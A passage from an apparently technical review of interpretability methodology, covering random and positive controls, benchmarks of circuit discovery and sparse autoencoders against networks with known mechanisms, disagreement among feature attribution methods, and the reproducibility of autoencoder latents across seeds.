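| Training produced this representation | Random weights, with the method applied afresh | The network may not use the representation |
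| The later layers compute it | Random layers above trained embeddings | The same |
| The activations are related to these labels | Shuffled labels, with a new probe | An untrained network may show the same relation |
| The autoencoder's learned latents matter | A random dictionary with equally many latents and active latents | The latents may not be the network's own features |
| These components perform the task | Random circuits of the same size | Another circuit may perform it equally well |
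| The network implements this algorithm | The same class of map, fitted to random networks | Another algorithm may fit too |

Shuffling labels is a weak control for claims about what a network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues retrained whole networks on shuffled labels, but in a probing experiment the researcher usually shuffles only the labels given to the probe. The probe on the random BERT would probably pass this test, because the random BERT's activations contain information about words that go with good and bad reviews. The test only rules out the possibility that the probe succeeded by fitting noise.

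Méloux and colleagues also suggest applying a random rotation to the activations. This is a suitable control for claims that individual neurons represent concepts, since a rotation mixes the neurons together. It is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because applying the same rotation to the probe's weights gives the same score.

The kind of random weights also matters. Heap and colleagues got results closer to the trained model's when they used random weights with the same means and variances as the trained ones than when they used the weights from before training, perhaps because weights grow during training. A finding that beats only the untrained model may therefore depend on the size of the weights rather than on what the network has learned.

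A random circuit of the same size is often too easy to beat. Most random sets of 26 heads from GPT-2 small, the size of Wang and colleagues' circuit, would leave out a step that the task needs, so even a mediocre circuit would do better. A harder test draws the same number of heads from each layer as the circuit has, or draws only from heads whose ablation affects the score. To check whether the search procedure finds circuits too readily, researchers have to run it on random networks, as Méloux and colleagues did.

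A method can beat any of the first four nulls even if the network doesn't use what the method found. For example, training might lead GPT-2 small to mark repeated names in some layer, and a probe for that mark might be more accurate on the trained network than on any random network. But if removing the mark doesn't change the preference for "Mary", the mark isn't necessary for the task.

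## Calibrating methods on networks with a known mechanism

Random controls measure only how often a method reports a mechanism where none exists. Researchers measure how often it finds a mechanism that does exist, and how much of its report is then wrong, by building small networks whose mechanism they know, running the method on them and counting its errors. Hudson's case for relying on one trusted method depends on this kind of calibration.

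### Counting the errors

Suppose the true circuit has 10 edges and a method returns 12, of which 8 belong to the true circuit. Precision is the fraction of the returned edges that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the true edges that the method returned:

precision = 8/12 = 0.67,  recall = 8/10 = 0.80

Most methods give every edge a score, and the researcher keeps the edges above a threshold. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. The last column in this invented example is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high.

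| Threshold | Edges returned | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 12 | 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Low | 25 | 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

To avoid choosing a threshold, many researchers report the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 when every true edge scores higher than every false one, and 0.5 on average when scores are random.

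A method can have a high AUROC but low precision, because circuits are small compared with the networks that contain them. In a network of 1,000 edges with a true circuit of 57, a method that finds 90% of the true edges and wrongly includes 10% of the others returns about 51 true edges and 94 false ones, so its precision is 0.35.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to write it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what transformer components can do. Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does, while select-aggregate operations choose positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

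One of their programs computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. It marks each x with a 1 and every other token with a 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For the input "xacx" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. Trace the program as a graph of operations.
2. Work out which values each variable can take.
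3. Translate each operation into an MLP or an attention block.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that every input is ready when a block needs it.
5. Give each variable its own part of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others, and stack the blocks.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

The compiled network for counting x's has a residual stream of 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. One MLP and one attention head perform the whole computation. The standard design alternates attention and MLP layers, so the network also has one of each that does nothing. If a circuit-discovery method includes either of these idle layers, the researcher can be certain that it has made an error.

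Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights, and no two of their variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues made some compiled networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, which forces variables to overlap. But components that were entirely zero before compression stay zero.

### Training a network to follow a program

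Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, used compiled networks as templates for training new ones. They assigned each component of the compiled circuit to a component in the same layer of a new transformer, which also had spare heads with no assigned role. Training then penalised three kinds of error:

1. The new network gives a wrong answer on an ordinary input.
2. The two networks disagree after the same swap, in which an assigned component takes its value from a different input.
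3. The output changes when a component with no role takes its value from a different input.

Gupta and colleagues added the third penalty to an existing training method because a network can satisfy the first two while components outside the circuit still affect its output. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2 and the assigned component does so correctly, while one spare component adds x and another subtracts it. The answers are right, and swapping the assigned component has the right effect. But swapping either spare component changes the output, so the supposed circuit is not the whole mechanism. When Gupta and colleagues trained networks without the third penalty, components outside the circuit did affect the output.

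The resulting benchmark, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. All but one follow compiled programs, and the other performs a simplified version of indirect object identification. Training of the 16 main networks continued until both kinds of swap gave the right result on every validation example. The weights are distributed much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's are.

Gupta and colleagues also checked their known circuits with ablations not used in training. Under mean ablation, only components in the circuit mattered, but under zero ablation some components outside it did too. They took this as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely correct, though it also fits the common view that zero ablation is unreliable.

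### Which circuit-discovery methods do well

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main networks. ACDC removes edges one at a time and keeps each removal that barely changes the output. Subnetwork probing, which has one version for edges and another for whole components, trains a mask that switches off as much of the network as possible while preserving the behaviour. They also tested edge attribution patching, both in its plain form and with integrated gradients, a variant that averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs. ACDC and the integrated-gradients variant did best, with no significant difference between them, and plain edge attribution patching did poorly. ACDC outperformed component-level subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons against circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between the two.

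*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) reran the five methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench. The precision and recall below are medians for circuits with no more edges than the true circuit.

| Method | Precision | Recall | AUROC over all thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.979 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.960 |
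| The same with integrated gradients | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.975 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.855 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.848 |

Even the best methods missed about two fifths of the true edges at this size, despite AUROCs above 0.95. Larger circuits recover more of the true edges. When ACDC could keep 5% of a network's edges, its median recall was 0.762 and its median precision was 0.420. At 10%, recall rose to 0.978 and precision fell to 0.343. The ranking of the leading methods also depends on how AUROC is calculated. ACDC has the highest median AUROC when the curve uses every available threshold, but integrated gradients ranks first when the curve uses only ten fixed circuit sizes.

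The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced, includes one network with a known circuit for indirect object identification. Its other networks are ordinary language models, for which nobody can compute precision or recall. There, the benchmark scores how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full network N:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

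where m is the logit difference and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that behaves like the full network has f = 1. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1 across circuit sizes, so 0 is best.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
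| Integrated gradients over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Random scores should average 0.5 but got 0.44 here, which suggests that small differences in the first column mean little. The result for exact patching is harder to dismiss. It did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the known circuit, even though the gradient methods only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together. By contrast, information flow routes, which includes an edge when one component's output resembles the next one's input, ranked the known edges fairly well but found circuits that reproduced the models' behaviour badly.

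*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on this benchmark, reports that two strategies worked particularly well for circuits: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose effects were unstable. Both fit the reasoning behind robustness analysis, but the competition measured faithfulness, not the recovery of known edges.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

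A sparse autoencoder needs activations with many features, and the InterpBench networks have too few. Researchers therefore generate activations from known directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. As in real data, some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and some can occur only with a parent feature, as "golden retriever" requires "dog".

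They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 latents each, matched every latent to the feature with the closest true direction, and scored it as a detector of that feature. The best type, the Matryoshka autoencoder, reached an average F1 of about 0.88. It trains nested portions of its dictionary to each reconstruct the activation, which encourages general features to come first. Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information the autoencoders failed to extract. Allowing more latents to be active raised recall and lowered precision, the same trade-off as for circuits.

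Good reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether an autoencoder had found the true features. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which pick latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction improved but the match got worse. On a real model, where the match can't be measured, the autoencoder would appear to have improved.

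### Planted causes for attribution methods

Attributions can be checked against the rule that produced the labels or against the information that the trained network relies on. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses the rule. In its simplest dataset, only 5 of 20 input features affect the label, and a formula gives each one's share. The network classifies about 92% of the test examples correctly, and the paper scores attributions only on those. But a network can give the right label without following the rule, and an attribution that accurately describes the network would then count as an error.

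*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) tries to ensure that the network relies on the object itself. Its images show geometric shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books, so the shape should be the only useful clue. In a photograph of a bird, a network might rely on the sky instead.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) measured what the network relies on. They used artificial pictures of birds with separate parts, such as beaks and wings, and defined a part's importance as the drop in the network's output when they removed it. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the network was familiar with such pictures. They extended the method to silhouettes, time series made from the birds' outlines, and tables of numbers. Because they measured importance from the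 network's own behaviour, they could do so even for their time-series classifier, whose F1 was only 0.63. They tested nine attribution methods and found significant limitations.

Under this definition of importance, if either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, both count as unimportant, because removing one changes nothing. For tabular data, the intervention lowers one number by 0.01, so the "true" importance is nearly proportional to the gradient. This gives gradient-based methods an advantage in that test, regardless of how well they work elsewhere.

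### Does the result transfer?

The usual objection to these testbeds is that they are cleaner than natural networks. InterpBench networks have more natural weights than Tracr's, but each performs a single small task. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) adds that a compiler supplies labels for the variables, which nobody has for a natural network. Its own test with planted interactions assumed that interactions were few and that the candidate list included the right ones. Natural mechanisms may violate both assumptions.

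Gupta and colleagues reply that a method that can't find the circuit in a small, simple network won't find it in a large one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make a similar argument for autoencoders, since the artificial features they use are linear directions and so meet the method's assumption. Failing these tests would then be evidence against a method, even if passing them is not evidence that it works elsewhere.

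This argument holds only if the testbed is easier in every way that matters to the method, and sometimes it is harder. Gupta and colleagues found that their networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to perfect accuracy, and suggested this as a reason edge attribution patching performed poorly. A weakness that depends on such gradients may not appear in a language model. Edge attribution patching did much better in tests by Tan and colleagues, who used other networks to choose how to convert its scores into circuits. Researchers should therefore find out why a method failed on a testbed before rejecting it.

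Success can also depend on details of the testbed. When Chanin varied the artificial data for the spurious correlation removal benchmark in reasonable ways, the rank correlation between the benchmark's scores and the autoencoders' match to the true features ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. A researcher who had tried only the most favourable version would have trusted the benchmark. Varying the testbed guards against this mistake, but only for the properties researchers think to vary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list "unknown unknowns" among the limits of their data, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

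Some researchers reduce the gap by planting a mechanism in a real language model. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds units to GPT-2 small and three larger models, for tasks such as choosing "he" or "she". Some of these units write directly along the direction that separates the two answers. The researcher then knows one way that an otherwise unmodified network reaches the answer, though the planted mechanism may still be simpler than those the network learned.

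Calculating precision and recall also requires treating one circuit as correct, but Chen and colleagues found two very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. If a built network also has more than one adequate subgraph, a method may return one that works and still get a low score. Tan and colleagues' method, which learns from known circuits to recognise the edges of new ones, recovered edges better than component-level subnetwork probing, with a mean average precision of 0.489 compared with 0.352. But the circuits from subnetwork probing reproduced the networks' behaviour more faithfully, with a distance of 0.138 compared with 0.179. Edge recovery matters for a claim about how the network works, and faithfulness for a claim that a subgraph is sufficient.

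### Positive controls

A positive control is a case that a researcher builds to contain a real effect, which the whole analysis must detect. It is most useful when the main result is that something is absent. Suppose a researcher reports that GPT-2 small uses the same circuit for two sentence templates. The circuits may be the same, or the analysis may be too crude to tell them apart. To find out, the researcher could train a small network to use different heads for the two templates and check that the same analysis detects the difference.

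*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies such controls within the model under study. One measurement estimates the exponent with which a loss grows along a direction, which is normally 2. Before looking at the main results, the researchers required the estimate to exceed 3 for a planted direction with a true exponent of 4 (it was 4.00), and to be close to 2 for a planted ordinary direction (2.00) and a random control (2.002). If the same measurement then finds nothing unusual, the reason is unlikely to be a broken estimator.

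A positive control must have the effect that the test is meant to detect. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines a test of whether ablating a feature damages predictions of its concept more than other predictions. Its positive control is to ablate the gradient of the logit for the concept's token, because ablating this direction ought to have that effect.

| Model and layer | Control detected | Control had the wrong effect |
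|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia-160m, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |
| Pythia-410m, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |

In 93% of the cases in the last row, the ablation damaged the concept less than it damaged other predictions, so there was no effect of the intended kind to detect. The 7% in that row is therefore not evidence that the test is insensitive. For the same reason, the paper uses the control only for the two layers of the smaller model. It acknowledges that a weakness remains, because the same score determines both whether a control is valid and whether the test detected it.

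A control can also be too easy. If the planted effect is ten times as strong as the one a researcher wants to rule out, detecting it is little evidence that the method would detect the weaker effect. Planting effects of several sizes shows where detection begins to fail.

### From error rates to agreement

The earlier arithmetic of agreement used invented rates for how often a method gives a positive result on true and false claims. Calibration can provide estimates of these rates. Suppose the network in the 12-edge example has 100 edges, 90 of them outside the circuit. The method returned 8 of the 10 true edges and 4 of the 90 false ones, so the likelihood ratio for a returned edge is

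(8/10) / (4/90) = 18

A random edge has a 0.10 probability of being in the circuit, which rises to 0.67, the method's precision, if the method returns that edge. But precision changes with the size of the network. With the same two rates and a 10-edge circuit among 1,000 edges, the method would return about 44 false edges, and its precision would be 0.15. Researchers who apply a calibration to another network should therefore start from the two rates, not the precision.

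Calibration can also show whether methods share errors, which is otherwise difficult to establish. Suppose a second method has the same rates as the first. If the two erred independently, an edge that both returned would have a likelihood ratio of 18², or 324, and a 0.97 probability of being real. But if both return the same 7 true edges and the same 3 false ones on the test network, the combined ratio is (7/10)/(3/90), or 21, and the probability is 0.70, hardly better than with one method. A researcher who publishes only separate scores for the two methods leaves out this combined ratio, which readers need to judge how strongly the methods' agreement supports an edge.

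These estimates are uncertain when there are few tests. Finding 8 of 10 true edges is compatible with a real recall anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.97, even if we treat the edges as independent trials. Testing more networks helps only if the networks differ. Tan and colleagues excluded 48 of the 86 InterpBench networks because the circuits in those 48 duplicated the circuits in 8 others.

A larger sample does not solve the problem when the real model lies outside the tested range. The largest network in Tan and colleagues' test had 1,520 edges, compared with 32,491 in GPT-2 small. If the false positive rate in GPT-2 small were 0.20 instead of 0.044, the likelihood ratio would fall from 18 to 4, and the calibration would not reveal it. Shared errors are a particular danger because the testbed may lack their cause. For example, two ablation methods might never make the same mistake on networks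 without backup heads but both make it on GPT-2 small. A positive control planted in the real model can check whether a method still detects an effect there. It can't provide the false positive rate, because that requires knowing which of the model's own components play no part in the task.

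## Comparing attribution methods with one another

Two attribution methods can both respond to a model's weights and do well on testbeds, yet still rank the inputs differently on a network whose mechanism nobody knows. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the results conflict.

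### How often methods disagree

The data scientists cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. All but one thought the scores were not comparable across methods. Krishna and colleagues therefore defined four measures that compare the top k features of two explanations. For example, one explanation of a loan decision might list income (+), age (−) and debt (+), and another might list income (−), debt (+) and age (−).

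| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both lists | 3/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared features with the same sign | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared features in the same position | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared features with the same sign and position | 0 |

Two further measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs in the same order, apply to any set of features the user chooses.

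Krishna and colleagues compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input, integrated gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME randomly switches off parts of the input and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, giving more weight to versions close to the original. KernelSHAP does the same, but with weights that make the coefficients equal Shapley values.

Krishna and colleagues compared 15 pairs of methods for explaining a neural network on COMPAS, a dataset with seven features of criminal defendants. Ten of the pairs had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Feature agreement was somewhat higher, but it is a weak measure here because it was computed on the top five features, and any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three. Random sets would score 0.71 on average.

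For a network that sorts news sentences by topic, the comparison covered the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, compared with about 0.02 by chance. For an image classifier, agreement depended on whether the methods scored segments or pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each picture, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their correlation was 0.001.

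On tabular data, the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed with those in the other.

### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that included it and gradient × input in 7%. About a third of their reasons were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about how well the explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because even saliency maps of untrained networks can look convincing.

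Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

### Three answers for one function

Methods can disagree even when each one is calculated perfectly. Take the function f(x, y) = xy at the point (2, 3), where its value is 6, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the input that stands for the absence of both features. The gradient is (y, x), or (3, 2). Multiplying it by the input gives (3 × 2, 2 × 3), or (6, 6). Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline before multiplying, so the score for x is

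2 × ∫₀¹ 3α dα = 3

and the score for y is also 3.

| Method | Scores for x and y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (3, 2) | How fast does the output change if one input moves slightly? |
| Gradient × input | (6, 6) | How much would the output fall if one input went to zero and the slope stayed the same? |
| Integrated gradients | (3, 3) | How should the total change from the baseline be divided between the inputs? |

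All three are correct. A small increase in x raises the product faster than the same increase in y. Setting either input to zero removes the whole 6, so the middle scores add up to 12. Integrated gradients divides the 6 equally because both inputs grow in proportion along the line.

The integrated gradients scores change with the baseline. With a baseline of (4, 0), x scores −3 and y scores 9. The score for x is now negative because x falls from 4 at the baseline to 2 at the input. Two analysts who both report "integrated gradients" but use different baselines can therefore disagree about whether x raises or lowers the output.

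Requiring the scores to add up to the change in output still leaves more than one possible set of scores. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that one prediction cannot determine the scores of many features. In the example, any two scores that add up to 6 would meet the requirement.

### Methods as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods, including all six in the Krishna study, solve versions of one problem. Each finds the linear function g that best matches the model f around an input x₀:

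g* = the g that minimizes the average of ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) over ξ

Here ξ is a random disturbance that defines the neighbourhood, and ℓ measures the mismatch. SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise to the input and matches gradients, and it becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scales the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1, and it becomes gradient × input when the factor stays close to 1. LIME and KernelSHAP both switch features on and off. These similarities account for the pairs that agreed on COMPAS.

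Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation is best everywhere. If an explanation g approximates a model f well in one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least the distance between f and the closest linear function. That distance is zero when f is linear, so the theorem does not apply. Even then, the gradient returns the weights while the other family returns the weights multiplied by the input, and these can rank features differently.

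The choice of test also affects which methods do best. Han and colleagues explained a network that predicts life expectancy, then perturbed the features that each method had ranked least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were among the best at finding unimportant features. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best.

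*Local Additive Feature Attribution* concludes that a disagreement is informative about the model only if the methods share their baseline, path, disturbances and definition of an absent feature. It recommends these checks before reporting a disagreement:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or pixels.
2. Compare their baselines and how they treat absent features.
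3. Rerun each method with more samples or steps to measure its approximation error.

These checks are sensible, but the conclusion is too strong. For a linear model with a zero baseline, gradient × input and integrated gradients give identical scores, so a gap between them shows that the model is not linear between the baseline and the input. In the xy example, the difference between (6, 6) and (3, 3) shows that the two inputs interact. In another example from the same paper, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, the gradient is 0.034 and integrated gradients gives 0.993. Together, these values show that raising x from zero to 1 changed the output a great deal, but that the function is nearly flat at x = 1. A researcher can learn this from the disagreement only by knowing what each method computes.

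### What the impossibility theorem says

A user often wants to know what would happen if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of methods cannot reliably answer this. The class contains every method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method Φ is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline distribution μ:

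Σⱼ Φ(f, μ, x)ⱼ = f(x) − E f(X), with X drawn from μ

An attribution method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Suppose a model f has one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and that f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Every complete method must give the feature a score of 1. The output could rise steadily and keep rising past x = 1, or it could climb to 1.2 at x = 0.8 and then fall through 1 at x = 1. Increasing the feature slightly from 1 raises the output in the first case and lowers it in the second, but the score is the same.

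The theorem extends this to many features. For any two behaviours near the input, no test that uses only the feature's score can guarantee a better trade-off than random guessing:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which the test correctly identifies the two behaviours. The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, which excludes features that are only present or absent, and that part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized neural networks usually meet this last condition, but linear models do not. The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient correctly detects the effect of a small enough change.

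Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same misleading model gives the same score under every complete and linear method. If SHAP and integrated gradients agree that a feature has a positive score, their agreement therefore does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misinterprets the theorem as proof that methods must disagree.

A worst case need not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on trained networks, using five tabular and three image datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on single pixels.

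*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) finds that common explanations become informative once the user knows that the model is simple or robust in a suitable sense. The user can instead change the feature and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for a ten-feature model whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 runs would detect a specified level of sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

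### Measurements on language models

*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero et al., 2026) compared the 20 highest-scoring tokens from five methods on 5,000 medical abstracts. The methods converged in well-defined disease categories, where the model was accurate, and diverged in ambiguous ones. Agreement may therefore depend as much on the text as on the quality of the methods, because an abstract with a few unmistakable disease terms gives every method the same candidates.

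Methods can also agree closely because they rely on the same crude cue. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) compares ways of selecting 30% of the neurons in two language models with 8 billion parameters. Selections by LRP, integrated gradients and a consensus method had a mean Jaccard overlap of about 0.63–0.68, against 0.18 for random selections. Including a consensus among the methods probably raised the average. Three simpler selectors, based on weight sizes or activations, overlapped by 0.72 in the attention layers of LLaMA-3.1-8B, more than the attribution methods did, but by only 0.44 in its MLPs. According to the paper, weight size dominated the ranking in the attention layers, and the simpler selectors agreed closely only where they could all follow it.

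Baselines are a particular problem in language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied integrated gradients with a baseline of all zeros, which corresponds to no real sentence. The scores were concentrated on the earliest tokens, because language models tend to direct attention to the start of a text whatever it contains. A method without this baseline would give different scores, and averaging the two sets would preserve part of the distortion.

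The model itself also limits how much agreement to expect. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. In one experiment, it ranked tokens by the attention they received in ten copies of a language model with slightly perturbed weights. The rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.637, even though the method was the same each time.

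### Averaging and voting

Many researchers respond to disagreement by combining the methods. *MESD* (2026) proposes a weighted average of normalized scores from explainers such as SHAP and LIME. Whether an average helps depends on what the methods estimate. Write each method's score for a feature as aᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, where θᵢ is the exact answer to that method's question and eᵢ is its error. The average over n methods is

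(1/n) Σ θᵢ + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

If the errors are independent with mean zero and equal variance σ², the average error across n results has variance σ²/n. Ten runs of LIME with different random samples estimate the same quantity θ, so averaging them reduces noise but not shared bias. When methods estimate different quantities θᵢ, adding more methods brings the result closer to an average of those different quantities.

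In the xy example, the three methods average to (4, 3.67). These numbers are not slopes, and they add up to 7.67 instead of 6. The average also depends on which methods the researcher included. Adding SmoothGrad, which gives (3, 2) like the gradient, would increase x's relative lead over y without providing new information about the function.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) checked whether such an average made sense in their system for predicting loan defaults. Of the 17 features, SHAP and LIME had eight in common in their top tens, compared with about six expected by chance. The correlation between their rankings was 0.43 and not statistically significant (p = 0.18). This gives some support to a combined list of important features, but little to a combined ranking.

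Averaging explanations can also hide disagreement about sign. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages explanations from three kinds of model and presents the cancellation of conflicting signs as an advantage. But scores of 0.4 and −0.4 then average to zero, the same result as for a feature that scores zero in every explanation. Publishing the spread beside the average would distinguish the two cases.

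Voting has a similar weakness. *WISCA* (2025) compared consensus rules on tabular data with known relevant features. Voting did badly on three datasets where one contributing model had trained poorly. The paper's own weighted rule did better in most cases.

When two features carry nearly the same information, which one a model relies on may vary arbitrarily between training runs. Averaging attributions across retrained models can remove this arbitrariness. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) averaged LIME scores over 30 independently trained classifiers of breast tumours for this reason. The average supports a claim about which features such models tend to use, but it may be wrong about any one model. If half the models used only the first feature and half only the second, the average would give weight to both, although no model used both.

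*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains the model so that different attribution methods agree. If this makes the model more nearly linear, the methods may agree because the quantities they measure are now similar. But the agreement is then partly a product of the training objective, and isn't evidence about a model trained only for accuracy.

A researcher can also test the competing explanations. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) took 60 errors by language models, masked the highest-scoring tokens one after another, and counted how many it took to change the wrong answer. Two versions of LRP required fewer masked tokens than the gradient. This is a fair comparison for a claim about masking, though Han and colleagues' results suggest that another kind of disturbance could favour another method. To test a claim about the second "John" in the GPT-2 small example, the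 researcher can replace that word and measure the effect without first deciding which attribution to believe.

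## Retraining a sparse autoencoder with another seed

A sparse autoencoder learns its own units, starting from random weights, whereas an attribution method scores existing words, pixels or heads. Suppose one run on GPT-2 small produces a latent that responds to repeated names. If a second run on the same activations produces no such latent, the first may have been a result of the random starting weights. To find out how common this is, researchers retrain the autoencoder with new seeds and keep the language model, the text and all other settings the same.

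### Estimating how often a latent reappears

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, use this procedure:

1. Train N + 1 autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, each with its own seed, and choose one as the anchor.
2. For each latent in the anchor, find the decoder direction in another run with the highest cosine similarity to its own.
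3. Count a match if that similarity is at least 0.7.
4. Repeat this for all N other runs. A latent with X matches has an estimated reappearance probability of p̂ = X/N.

They call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. These cutoffs require many runs. With only three comparisons, a latent that reappears 75% of the time would match in all three 42% of the time and look perfectly stable. The threshold of 0.7 is far above the best match expected among random directions, but it allows two directions to be about 45 degrees apart, so a match means they are closely related but not necessarily the same.

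### One plane, two dictionaries

A latent can fail to reappear even when both autoencoders describe the activations equally well. Suppose one part of the activations varies only within a plane and points in every direction equally often. Latents cannot have negative activations, so a dictionary needs at least three directions to cover the plane. Run A places them at 0°, 120° and 240°, and run B at 60°, 180° and 300°.

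Run A can reconstruct the activation (1, 0) with its latent at 0° alone. Run B has to add its latents at 60° and 300°:

(0.5, 0.87) + (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

Run B reconstructs an activation at 60° with one latent, while run A needs two. Both dictionaries reconstruct every point in the plane exactly with at most two latents, and neither is sparser on average. But each direction in run A is 60° from the nearest one in run B, a cosine of 0.5. None of run A's three latents reappears in run B, although both dictionaries span the same plane.

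The tie depends on the activations being evenly spread. If they clustered at 0°, 120° and 240°, a strict enough sparsity rule would favour run A's dictionary, and different seeds could converge on it.

### How many latents reappear

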